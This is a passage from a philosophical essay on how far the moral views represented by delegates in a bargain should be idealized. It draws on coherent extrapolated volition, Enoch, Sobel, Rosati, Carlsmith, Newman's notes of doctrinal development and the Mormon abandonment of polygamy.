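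Yudkowsky thinks people who disagree could accept CEV mainly because it is "just about the least jerky thing you can do". Someone who programmed an AI with their own favourite future would be a jerk to everyone who wanted a different one. Giving people exactly what they ask for would let them hurt themselves with careless wishes, and extrapolating only one's friends would wrong everyone else. A fixed list of good values would be no better, because if the ancient Greeks had given a superintelligence such a list, they might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that.

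People who disagree about the result can also agree on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two scientists who believe in different values for the mass of the electron. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure, and both would dislike a compromise, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, Alice cannot easily persuade Carol that the AI should extrapolate Alice's wishes and ignore Bob's, unless Carol expects to end up agreeing with Alice. It makes more sense for all of them to agree that the AI should extrapolate everyone's wishes. The entry acknowledges that such agreement is easier while nobody knows the answers.

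Unlike the scientists, people with different moral views may not agree on how to find out who is right. A believer who thinks moral truth comes from revelation does not see centuries of argument as a neutral test, and may expect to lose her faith along the way. She could think the procedure biased against her before it has produced any result. It might still be the best offer available to her, since any rival proposal would also come from someone with views of their own, but she would have to give up more than the scientists would.

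### Why correct attitudes at all?

Subjectivists think that things are good for a person because of the person's own attitudes. Most of them appeal to corrected attitudes, but Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, thinks they have no principled reason to do so.

He compares idealizing people's attitudes to fixing a watch. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to put in a fresh battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, and there would be no point in fixing the watch. Similarly, improving people's attitudes makes sense if the attitudes are a way of finding out what is good, but if they make things good, the attitudes people actually have should be enough.

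A subjectivist could reply that theories based on actual desires give absurd answers, as with the petrol, and that corrected desires give better ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but says that a theory needs more in its favour than getting the right answers. Otherwise the subjectivist has just started with actual attitudes and patched the theory wherever it went wrong. Enoch also thinks it doesn't help that people already trust informed desires more than uninformed ones, because the best explanation of this habit is that they implicitly believe in a truth about value that informed people are better at detecting.

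Subjectivists can still reply, he allows, that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer an improved replacement. Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists, including Railton and Brandt, offered their theories as replacements of this kind, which makes the conclusion less damaging than it looks.

Sobel's own reply is that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing itself. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage as she imagines it. Correcting her picture lets her desire respond to what the marriage would actually be like, and a subjectivist can care about this without believing in any value independent of desire.

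Sobel supports this with the example of an ice cream tasting. Careful testers clear the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order so that each spoonful gives an accurate impression of its flavour. They need not know which flavour the taster likes best, and they are not trying to steer the result. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealize to rig the answers. A common complaint about their theories is that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and anyone who wanted to rig the results would choose a more predictable method.

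Enoch also says that the point of subjectivism is to connect what is good for people with people as they actually are. Sobel answers that a benefit need not be alien to someone just because they do not want it yet. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask on the grounds that any resulting desires would not be their own.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that there is no satisfactory statement of an idea both sides rely on, that a person's good must fit or resonate with them. If that is right, it is hard to say which theories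 are true to the spirit of subjectivism.

### What the dispute means for a delegate

A delegate does not need a theory of what makes things valuable. How far to idealize the environmentalists' view depends on whether they get a seat because their view might be right or because they have a stake in the outcome.

Enoch's watch example supports idealizing a view if someone includes it in the bargain because it might be right. Kira, who wants to know which moral theory is right, has the same reason to correct a theory as to repair a watch. The correction can involve centuries of argument or a change in the theory's basic values, if these improve accuracy.

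If the adherents have a seat in the bargain because they have a stake in it, the delegate is trying to find out what they want. Their demand for trees is misleading evidence of this, like a wrong reading on a watch. What they want does not depend on what they demand, so the delegate has a principled reason to correct the demand. Enoch's objection does not apply, because the delegate is not claiming that anyone's attitudes make the grassland valuable.

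Sobel's reply still holds in this setting, and it helps decide how far the correction should go. The adherents wanted to restore a forest that had never existed, so their demand was not for the plain as it is. More accurate information brings a view's demands into line with the things they are about, but a more patient character does not. Patient environmentalists might make different demands about snowmobiles without having a more accurate picture of them. Sobel's argument therefore supports giving adherents a full and vivid understanding of their options, but not changing their character.

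Vivid understanding can change basic values. An environmentalist who grasps what it is like for a fawn to starve may no longer want to leave the wilderness alone. On Sobel's account, she never quite wanted the wilderness as it is. Other environmentalists could say that pity has distracted her from what she knew before. The delegate has no neutral way to settle this, so the cautious course is to stop idealizing a view where its adherents would start to disagree about whether a change corrects it.

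Sobel briefly mentions another defence of idealizing, that people who form their desires from accurate information are more rational. This may matter in a theory of value, but it is a weak argument for changing a delegate's instructions, because people's claim to a seat does not depend on how rational they are.

Enoch's point about people as they actually are also still applies, and more strongly here than in its original setting. A subjectivist can revise a theory without wronging anyone, but a delegate who ignores what adherents want, because they would want something else after a thousand years of reflection, has to explain to living people why their own wishes do not count. The best explanation would be that they asked for this. Some people do want others to act on their considered judgment and not their current opinion, and Yudkowsky's 2004 wording allows for this, since it extrapolates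 people "as we wish that extrapolated". A delegate could therefore idealize each view as far as its adherents would like. But their wishes about how to be corrected may also be mistaken, and it is not obvious why those wishes should have more authority than their wishes about forests. This approach would also give some views much more reflection than others, since a humble tradition might ask for centuries of it and a confident one for none.

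### The same problem in the justification of laws

Political philosophers face a similar choice about whom a law must satisfy. Many liberals believe that a state may force people to obey a law only if it can justify the law to each of them with reasons they could accept. This is the ideal of public justification.

In *Against Public Reason* (2015), Enoch argues that supporters of public reason face a dilemma about idealization. Suppose a state wants to require vaccination against measles. If laws have to be acceptable to people as they are, someone will reject this one because of a false rumour and someone else will reject almost any law, so nothing will pass. The state could instead say that these people *would* accept the law if they were better informed and reasoned well. But the reason for justifying laws to people was respect for the actual people whom the state coerces, and they still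 object, so it isn't clear what the hypothetical agreement has to do with them. If everyone were perfectly informed and rational, they might all accept whatever is right, and then asking for their agreement would add nothing.

Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier favor moderate idealization. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus attributes to each person the reasons they would reach through a respectable amount of good reasoning, given human limits, so nobody is at fault for missing a conclusion that takes a lifetime of study. He also asks people to compare each proposed rule with having no shared rule on the matter. This makes agreement easier, because people with very different values can prefer several imperfect rules to none. Having no rule serves the same role as the default in Ord's account of moral trade.

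In *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014), Vallier defends moderate idealization partly for the sake of religious citizens. If the standard were full information and perfect rationality, a secular philosopher could dismiss any religious objection to a law by saying the objectors would lose their faith if they knew more. Under a moderate standard, their objections count, because ordinary good reasoning does not make believers give up their religion.

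Moderate idealization does not remove either half of the dilemma. Some people would reject a useful law even after a respectable amount of reasoning, and others would accept it only hypothetically. But Gaus has a reason for stopping there, which is that we should not hold people to rules whose justification they couldn't be expected to see. This standard can require less correction than light idealization does. If only a few specialists can tell that the plain was never a forest, the environmentalists won't discover this through ordinary good reasoning, so on Gaus's standard they still have reason to want the trees. Gaus is asking what we may demand of people, but a delegate is trying to get things for them, and so should use the specialists' knowledge anyway, just as a doctor uses knowledge that the patient lacks.

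Leaving views uncorrected is also less of a problem in a bargain than for a law that must satisfy everyone. A single objector can block such a law, but parties to a bargain can offer one another something in return, and a mistaken party will often accept a deal that it values for the wrong reasons. Uncorrected views are therefore more likely to waste resources than to block every agreement. Idealizing views too far is just as much of a problem in a bargain, because a deal between delegates for deeply idealized views might have no more to do with living people than a law accepted only by their hypothetical counterparts.

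Jonathan Quong avoids the dilemma by restricting the group to whom the state owes a justification. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he says that laws must be justifiable to reasonable citizens, whom he defines as people who already accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal persons, and that sincere people will disagree about how to live. These are the imagined citizens of an ideal liberal society, so their agreement does not depend on how many such people exist now. Critics object that this justifies laws only to people who already agree with liberalism. Quong accepts that it will not convert anyone, because he wants to show that a liberal society could justify its laws to its own citizens despite their deep disagreements.

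Applied to a bargain, Quong's approach would determine which views the deal has to satisfy, without correcting anyone's beliefs about grassland or God. The environmentalists' view would qualify if they accepted that other people may live differently. The view of a sect that wanted to impose its law on unbelievers would not, and the sect's refusal would not count against the deal. But the sect would keep any land and weapons it had, so the others might need to bargain with it anyway.

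## Do the objections to ideal advisors carry over to moral views?

On one definition, something is good for you if an ideal, perfectly informed version of you would advise you to pursue it. In the 1990s several philosophers attacked this definition, arguing that such an adviser could not settle what is good for a person. A delegate for an idealized moral view has a more modest role, because nobody expects it to define anything. But it depends on the same kind of imaginary figure, and some of the objections are more damaging when the thing being idealized is a moral view rather than a person.

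### From wanting to advising

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes how philosophers kept adding conditions to the definition once they had turned from a person's actual desires to informed ones. The person should know about the alternatives and be able to understand what they learn. They should have experienced the options, since they can't learn how two films would affect them just by reading about them, and they should reason well about means and ends. Someone who meets all these conditions may have little in common with the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart longs for a hard problem to work on, but we can infer very little from that desire about what would be good for the labourer.

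Sometimes the improvement removes the need itself, as with the cinemagoer whose informed self has no wish to look up the time of the film. In 1978 Robert Shope gave the name "conditional fallacy" to the mistake of explaining something by what would be true under certain conditions while forgetting that those conditions would change the thing itself. Railton's theory avoids this mistake by making the informed self an adviser.

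Idealizing a moral tradition can raise the same problem. Suppose Catholics were idealized to have perfect self-control. They would have little use for confession, so a delegate who copied their wishes might trade it away. Actual Catholics would then lose a practice that exists because they sin. The delegate has to ask what idealized Catholics would want for Catholics who sin.

Advice also needs a standard beyond what the advisor wants. John would like his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that shows only what suits John. Similarly, Shemmer argues, if my informed counterpart wanted leisure for himself and hard work for me, this would not make hard work good for me. Requiring the counterpart to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because a benevolent person tries to promote someone's wellbeing, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. Shemmer considers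 a more modest requirement, that the counterpart be able to justify the advice, if not to me then to somebody I have good reason to trust.

The circle is not a problem for a delegate, because the people who appoint it can tell it to promote their view's values. A problem arises if an idealizer has replaced those values. Shemmer imagines that my counterpart undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. He now wants me to convert too, though it would be unreasonable for me to. Idealization can change a moral view's values in the same way. If reflection has led the environmentalists' delegate to favour fencing lions off from antelope, the environmentalists can ask whether the delegate could justify the change to a field ecologist they trust.

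### Too many voices

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. The first of Sobel's four best-known objections is that a person's outlook changes over the years. If we idealize a woman as she is at twenty and again as she is at sixty, the two fully informed advisers may disagree. Listening to only one of them seems arbitrary. Combining their advice requires weighing one adviser's wishes against the other's, which is the old problem of comparing different people's wellbeing, but within a single life. Someone could claim that the two would agree, but that claim needs an argument.

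Traditions usually last longer than people and can change more. An idealizer who started from the Mormonism of 1880, before the church gave up polygamy, might reach a different view from one who started from today's Mormonism. Members of a tradition also disagree with each other at any one time, as the surveys of Catholics showed.

If a view has a seat because living people have a stake in the bargain, the choice of date is not arbitrary, since today's Mormons will live with the deal and those of 1880 will not. If it has a seat because it might be right, the present date has no special standing, but someone in Kira's position can divide her credence between the two versions and seat both. A delegation can likewise be divided to reflect disagreements among living members. A definition of a person's good in terms of her advisers has less room for disagreement. Its defender can say that neither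 of two lives is better for the woman when her advisers disagree, but if they disagree about most of the lives open to her, the definition gives her very little guidance.

### Living every life

Sobel's next two objections rest on the claims that nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A woman who has been a famous singer, for example, cannot find out what obscurity is like for someone who has never known anything else. Sobel thinks the most plausible way around this is amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end.

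Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The adviser looks back on each life with the memory of every other life, and may no longer be able to judge it properly. The process might also drive the adviser insane. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad, in which case there is no suitable adviser. More generally, Sobel thinks the limits that idealization removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

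Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Norlin (1995) explains her argument by comparing two kinds of choice. A person's later tastes will be the same whether they choose liquorice or peach ice cream. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, and that a theory could ask for all the information a person is *capable* of taking in, which Rosati might accept.

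How far these arguments apply to a moral view depends on what the view is about. The environmental ethic mainly compares states of forests and rivers, which doesn't require experiencing different lives. The arguments apply more strongly to a contemplative order. Its members may believe that forty years of silence reveal something that no description can convey, and an adviser who also remembers many noisier lives could not recover that experience. But the order's delegate only has to obtain remote land and freedom from interruption, and the monks can tell it what they need. Comparing silence with other ways of life becomes necessary only if someone idealizes the monks and asks whether they would stay once they knew everything they were missing.

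### Better off dead

Sobel's fourth objection is that an adviser who has experienced perfection might decide that its limited counterpart would be better off dead. This judgment may be biased, just as someone who suffers severe brain damage might judge their new life harshly because it compares badly with the old one, not because it is bad in itself. The objection doesn't assume that an adviser could never be right to recommend death.

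A delegate for a perfected view could be biased in the same way. The environmentalists' delegate might compare Yellowstone, with its hotels and traffic, to ecosystems that no road has ever crossed, see the park as a ruin, and offer it to the other parties in exchange for an untouched planet. Actual environmentalists would be appalled. The planet might really be worth more by their own view's standards, but the delegate could also have undervalued the park because it is used to imagining something better.

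The adherents could guard against this by forbidding the delegate to accept any deal that leaves them with less of what they now care about than they would have with no deal. This would sometimes block a trade that a better-informed environmentalist would rightly accept. If the adviser's verdict defines what is good for me, I can't take the same precaution, because I have no grounds for overruling a verdict that alarms me unless something else also determines what is good for me.

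### Why listen to a better self?

Rosati also asks why an ideal self's advice should matter to the person who receives it. She thinks that what is good for me must connect with what I care about, so learning that my informed self wants something for me should move me somewhat. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has the empathy she lacks, so it understands how this feels to them and wants her to be gentler. But she may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate is by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it, and she may say that the adviser isn't really her. According to Shemmer, Rosati is not sure how much this proves. The adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as its standpoint answers the concerns that made someone want a wider view.

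Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. He examines five of Rosati's arguments for it and finds that none succeeds. Even if he is right, this does not help a delegate much, because someone who claims to speak for people can hardly demand in their name a good they can never care about, though a benefactor could give it to them.

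Rosati objects that full information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot deal with ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu's reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, which is more useful here, is that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. Many traditions hold up such ideals. A Catholic who seldom prays may admire the saints and wish to be more like them, which gives her a reason to listen to a delegate for a more prayerful Catholicism than her own.

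In another respect, Rosati's objection is more serious for views. A man whose values have changed completely still has the same childhood and usually the same friends, so he can claim to be the person he was. A view has only its content and the community that hands it on. If an idealized Catholicism dropped the Eucharist and living Catholics rejected the new version, it would be hard to say what made it Catholicism. Murphy compares the problem to a familiar complaint about Rawls, that the decisions of imaginary people in an imaginary situation may not bind actual people.

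### Which conditions are ideal?

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases where learning more clearly improves a desire. For instance, someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A theory that appeals to ideal conditions needs a justification for its choice of conditions, and such cases alone cannot provide one, though they make it natural to think that a fully informed person's desires must be best.

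Requiring less information does not easily solve the problem. Loeb thinks that a theory limited to the science of a person's own day would make their good depend too much on when they lived. Rangers in Yellowstone killed wolves until the 1920s, partly to protect the elk, and an environmental ethic corrected only by what people knew at the time might have approved.

Moral views differ on which conditions are ideal for moral judgement. A contemplative order may hold that people see most clearly after years of prayer and fasting. A utilitarian may want everyone to grasp as vividly as possible what a caged hen feels. Philosophers tend to recommend full information and calm argument. Each of these choices probably favours the view of whoever makes it.

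The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in 2021. He had long been sympathetic to the theory that what you should value depends on what an ideal version of you would value. But the theory must specify which procedure produces the ideal version, and Carlsmith found difficulties in all three ways of choosing that procedure.

One option is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person's own attitudes are, and full information is the leading candidate. Carlsmith suspects that a version of himself with full information would need a brain roughly the size of a galaxy. He imagines this "galaxy Joe" asking for a world of tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human can understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a field of happy puppies. The theory denies that there is an independent truth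 about value that galaxy Joe might have seen more of, so it is hard to say whether he has gained an insight or gone wrong. The order in which he learns things may also change what he ends up wanting. And if someone can't work out what to want for its own sake from imperfect knowledge of the world, Carlsmith sees no reason to expect that they could from perfect knowledge.

The second way is to use whatever procedure the actual person favours. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. It is also unclear why a person's opinions about reflection should overrule all their other opinions. Someone might favour a procedure that locks in their false beliefs.

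The third is to use the procedure that the idealized person would favour, but this is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would choose. Many procedures would also pass this test, since a brainwashed person could easily come to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith also tried specifying a process outright, such as ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and checking one another's steps, but he saw no reason to prefer those numbers to a hundred copies or a billion years.

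Asking idealized adherents to approve their own idealization can be circular in a similar way. Most converts to a sect endorse their conversion, and so would adherents whom an idealizer had turned into utilitarians. A better test is whether people would approve each change before it happens to them. In the discussion of his essay, Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to idealize in small steps, each approved by the person the previous step produced. But a long series of such steps can still lead somewhere the original person would have refused to go.

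He allows that the indeterminacy may be tolerable, because different procedures might reach the same conclusions, or at least rule out the same things. For example, few idealized versions of Joe are likely to want the universe filled with helium. A delegate can use such partial agreement. Almost any way of idealizing the environmentalists would stop them from planting trees on ancient grassland, so the delegate can safely drop that demand. Different ways of idealizing them might give different answers about starving wild animals, so on that question the delegate has more reason to stay close to what adherents now think.

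Carlsmith's last worry is about passivity. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. The theory then implies only that you should do whatever you would do, which doesn't help you decide. At some point you have to choose, and your hypothetical selves can't do it for you. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self. Carlsmith still consults hypothetical selves, and imagines a civilization of them exploring arguments and ways of life, but he treats them as advisers who can't settle the question for him. He trusts them less as they become harder to understand. Similarly, a delegate could report what several idealized versions of a view would ask for, but someone would still have to decide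 which version the delegate should follow.

### Greenie's ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) thinks this decision belongs to the actual person. His example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might do equally well as a marine biologist, a conservationist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also be just as fulfilled as an eco-terrorist, or as the leader of a death cult that wants fewer humans. Someone who believes in objective values can rule out the last two because of the harm they do, but a subjectivist can appeal only to Greenie's desires and cannot rule them out so easily. There may be a single ideal Greenie who finds all these lives equally attractive and cannot choose, or several ideal Greenies, some of whom are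 horrified by the others.

Horne does not think Greenie should automatically follow the ideal self that is most like her. There is no obvious way to measure likeness, since we could count the desires that survive idealization, or weigh them by strength or by how long she has had them. The less similar selves are also as much Greenie as the more similar ones, because each is Greenie with better information and no mistakes in reasoning.

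Horne considers two solutions. In the democratic one, all the ideal selves vote on what Greenie should do, perhaps by ranking the options. The extreme selves might cancel one another out and leave a moderate winner, and he expects that a suitable voting rule could resolve ties. But Greenie could never work out the result for herself. If someone told her, she would know that the ideal selves had voted for reasons that contradict one another, so the verdict might not move her, which would break the link between reasons and desires that draws people to subjectivism.

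In the trusteeship solution, which Horne prefers, Greenie should do what one ideal self would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to become if she could survey them all. That self acts like the trustee of a fund, who uses their own judgment about the beneficiary's interests and does not take instructions. Greenie was idealized because she was ill informed, so it may seem odd to give her the final say. Horne replies that every candidate is already informed and consistent, and the choice among them is up to her. She need not pick the most familiar one, and might feel that the eco-terrorist was what she had been searching for all along. The solution requires a definite fact about which self she would choose, and Carlsmith's doubts apply here too, because her choice might depend on her mood that day.

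A tradition can't choose its trustee in this way unless its members agree. Suppose environmentalists are choosing among versions of their ethic devoted to wilderness, animal welfare and careful human stewardship. A third of them rank the versions in that order, another third rank animal welfare first, stewardship second and wilderness last, and the rest rank stewardship first, wilderness second and animal welfare last. Two thirds prefer wilderness to animal welfare, two thirds prefer animal welfare to stewardship, and two thirds prefer stewardship to wilderness. If they vote on one pair at a time and drop the loser, the version that enters last will win, so whoever sets the order decides the outcome.

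They could instead divide the seat among three delegates, one for each version, with a third of the weight each. This avoids the cycle, and nobody has to accept a trustee whom others chose. The environmentalists would also no longer act as one party, and if a few of them chose the eco-terrorist, that version would get a small share of the weight. Horne can leave Greenie free to choose because Greenie is choosing for herself. In a group, members who disagree with the choice have to live with it too, so it is no longer enough to say that any fully informed version will do.

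### A parliament of extrapolated selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that Sobel's objections could cause trouble for CEV, since working out what humanity would want may require extrapolating individual people first. But they think the objections lose much of their force because an AI that is trying to find out what someone values needs only to be reasonably accurate, while a definition of what is good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case.

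Muehlhauser and Williamson use the internal parliament from the first section, in which extrapolated versions of one person vote and trade. The parliament is meant to combine voices that disagree, so having too many of them is no longer an objection. Each version lives only its own life, so none needs amnesia, and neither amnesia objection applies. They think the fourth objection keeps its force. The versions may all have advanced so far that they look down on the original person, and a vote cannot correct a prejudice that all the voters share.

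In this model, no member has lived the other members' lives, so each may overvalue or undervalue parts of its own life. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the model might therefore fail as a definition of what is good for someone, but that the members' combined knowledge might still be enough for a good result. If the simulations have to be very accurate, we might also have duties to them.

It is also unclear which versions should get seats. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a random draw would give most seats to mad versions of her. Excluding them requires a test of madness, and any test will be contestable for many possible lives. Greenie's cult leader is well informed and consistent, so a test of those qualities would not exclude her. Admitting her is also risky, because if the members expect a lottery to settle disagreements, even one vicious version could threaten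 the rest into large concessions, as in Cederborg's example.

The model can represent a tradition by including versions of it that start from different dates and develop through different arguments and events. But how the organisers choose the versions determines how much weight each one has. Suppose a church is 200 years old and permitted polygamy for its first 50 years, when it was small. If they choose starting points evenly by date, a quarter of the parliament's members will start from the polygamous period. If they choose evenly among everyone who has ever belonged, and only 2 percent of members lived in those years, the share will be 2 percent. If they start only from living members, it may be zero. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't specify how to choose, and for a tradition the choice could matter as much as anything the parliament does afterwards.

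### Definitions and delegates

The arguments that nobody could appreciate every possible life are much more serious for a definition than for a delegate. A definition fails if it relies on an impossible adviser, but the environmentalists' delegate can bargain quite well with an ordinary specialist's knowledge of forests. Conflict between a person's earlier and later selves is also a bigger problem for a definition, which needs to resolve it, than for a delegation, which can seat several versions of a view and still reach a deal. The better-off-dead objection applies to delegates too, but people can limit what a delegate may give away.

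Rosati's question about authority and Loeb's about ideal conditions are problems for idealized moral views as well as for ideal advisers. A delegate who claims to speak for people needs their authority as much as an ideal adviser does. Carlsmith's version of Loeb's question is the hardest to answer by calling the method rough, because even a rough method needs a target. In what appears to be his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky compares the task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the programmer to choose "good moves" doesn't help, but the rules and a definition of winning determine what perfect play would be, so a program can approximate it even though no computer can work it out in full.

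Light idealization gives a delegate a target, which is set by the adherents' present values. The environmentalists want to keep ecosystems as nature made them, and their delegate can be more or less accurate about how to do this. If it makes a mistake about a grassland, an ecologist can show the adherents the error. With deep idealization, the adherents' present values no longer set the target. If different kinds of reflection lead to different conclusions and no fact makes one of them correct, then a longer simulation, or one with more versions of the adherents, will not make the delegate represent the view more accurately.

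People who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes can reject the last step. On their view, there are truths for centuries of reflection to discover, and the remaining question is which kind of reflection would discover them. But a delegate who found the truth could still have no authority to trade on living people's behalf.

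## If reflection would change adherents' minds, who keeps the seat?

A delegate gets its authority from the people it speaks for, but some of them might abandon the view it represents if they thought about it longer. Suppose 100 people must settle how to treat wild land. Sixty hold view A, that people should leave nature alone, and 40 hold view B, that people should intervene to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If everyone reflected carefully, 20 of the A group would move to B, 10 of the A group would move to C, a view nobody in the group holds today, and 10 of the B group would move to A.

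After reflection, A would have 40 people (60 − 30 + 10), B would have 50 (40 − 10 + 20) and C would have 10. An idealizer could instead keep each person with their current view and improve the two views. The A delegate might learn that some flower meadows disappear unless people mow them, and the B delegate might learn that removing wolves can leave deer to starve. Both would then change what they ask for but keep the same weight as before.

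| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count present beliefs | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Count reflected beliefs | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Idealize the views | 60, for an improved A | 40, for an improved B | 0 |

### Three ideas of fairness

Counting present beliefs is fair in the way an election is, because each person has one share and decides where it goes. An official has no right to change a voter's ballot, even if he can predict that she will regret her choice.

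Counting reflected beliefs also gives each person one share, but assigns it to the view she would favor after thinking the question through. Supporters can argue that most people want their views to be well considered, and that the current split between views may depend on which arguments people happened to hear first. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) follows this principle.

Idealizing the views makes most sense as fairness between communities. Suppose the A group has looked after a valley together for generations, and its members share a stake in the outcome. The group's size gives it its weight, and its delegate makes the best case for what the group stands for. Similarly, a political party that wins 60 seats keeps them when it corrects the mistakes in its programme. But this method uses reflection to change what the delegates ask for and ignores its effect on membership, even though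 half of the 60 people who give A its weight would leave if they reflected. The method also doesn't suit Kira, whose weights are her credences. Reflection that improved a theory would probably also change how likely she finds it, so she has no reason to update the theory and freeze its weight.

The first two methods differ over the 40 people who would change their minds. If the organisers count present beliefs, these people add weight to a view they would give up, and if they count reflected beliefs, the same people add weight to a view they now reject. Both methods affect 40 people, so the number affected can't settle which is fairer. However, the 40 could complain today about being counted for a view they reject, whereas they would have to reflect first to find out that they had a complaint about being counted for their present view.

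The forecast may also be wrong. Suppose it has an even chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, nobody would change their view. The expected count is then 50 for A, 45 for B and 5 for C. A delegation with these weights would follow neither principle exactly, but it would keep an uncertain forecast from having its full effect.

### Growth or corruption?

Anyone who idealizes the views has to know when an improved A is still A. John Henry Newman faced this problem in the 1840s, as an Anglican priest on his way to becoming a Catholic. Protestants said that the Catholic Church had corrupted early Christianity by adding to it, and Newman wanted a way to distinguish growth from corruption. He published his *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* in 1845 and revised it in 1878. Its fifth chapter, *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, describes seven "notes", or marks,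 of a faithful development:

1. Preservation of type. The parts keep their relation to one another, as when a chick grows into a bird and not a fish.
2. Continuity of principles. Doctrines can grow, but the principles behind them stay the same.
3. Power of assimilation. A living idea takes in material from outside and makes it part of itself.
4. Logical sequence. The later teaching follows from the earlier one, even if nobody reasoned it out at the time.
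5. Anticipation of its future. Early hints of the later teaching exist. Early monks mostly worked with their hands, but the author of the first monastic rule required a library in every house, so the scholarly Benedictines of later centuries did not betray the idea.
6. Conservative action on its past. The new teaching protects what came before.
7. Chronic vigour. Corruptions are short-lived, while true developments last.

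Newman warned that appearances can mislead. The emperor Augustus kept the old offices of the Roman Republic but held them all himself, so a real change of constitution looked small. A grub develops into a butterfly, though the two look nothing alike.

The notes test whether a view is still the same view after it develops, and a faithful development need not be a good one. Newman thought Lutheranism had moved by orderly steps from Luther's creed to the unbelief of some nineteenth-century German theologians, and concluded that this was a faithful development of Luther's idea. An idealizer who used the notes on the A group's view could therefore end up with a view that is still A but that most of the group would hate.

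The sixth note is awkward for any idealizer, because Newman says that a true development "corroborates, not corrects, the body of thought from which it proceeds", and idealizing a view consists largely of correcting it. The environmentalists can drop their plan to plant trees on ancient grassland without touching any principle, but a tradition that has taught a factual error as doctrine would fail this test if it openly corrected the error. Newman's view of religious conversion suggests a way round this. He thought converts mostly gain beliefs, and lose an old error indirectly, by accepting the opposite truth.

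People who agree on the history can still reach different verdicts. Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption* reports that the historian Edward Gibbon and Newman's brother Francis thought the whole Catholic system was one corruption after another. The theologians Edward Pusey and Ignaz von Döllinger accepted nearly all of it and believed that serious corruption began only in the nineteenth century. Newman originally called his notes "tests", but the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales accepts in *Development of Doctrine* that none of them is conclusive.

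Alasdair MacIntyre puts more weight on the reasons for a change. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that there is no neutral standard of reasoning outside all traditions, so the members of a tradition have to judge its progress by its own standards. He calls it an epistemological crisis when a tradition fails by those standards because its usual methods can no longer settle a problem. The members overcome the crisis if they find new ideas that solve the problem, explain why the old ideas could not, and are continuous with the beliefs that defined the tradition. If they instead discover that a rival tradition explains their failure better than they can, their own standards give them a reason to join it. The 20 people who would move from A to B might be in this position, and then no improved version of A would keep them.

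### The end of Mormon polygamy

*The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016) is the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' own history of the change, and it is frank about unflattering facts. From the early 1840s, members regarded plural marriage as a commandment. In 1882 Congress made it a crime for a man to live with more than one wife. In 1887 it dissolved the church's corporation and ordered the seizure of church property worth more than $50,000. Many leaders went into hiding or to prison.

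In May 1890 the Supreme Court upheld the seizures. That year it also upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote even to monogamous members who merely believed in plural marriage. The historian Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, considers this the most crucial development. The church's president, Wilford Woodruff, later said that God had shown him in a vision that the church would lose its temples if the practice continued. On September 25, 1890, he issued the *Official Declaration*, which became known as the Manifesto. In it he announces that he will submit to the law and advises members not to enter any marriage that the law forbids, but he does not call plural marriage wrong.

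A church conference accepted the Manifesto in October 1890, with some members abstaining, but many leaders thought it only suspended plural marriage. An incomplete church ledger lists 315 marriages performed outside the temples between October 1890 and September 1903, 25 of them plural. In 1904, the church threatened for the first time to excommunicate anyone who entered a new plural marriage. Some members who rejected this ruling formed their own groups.

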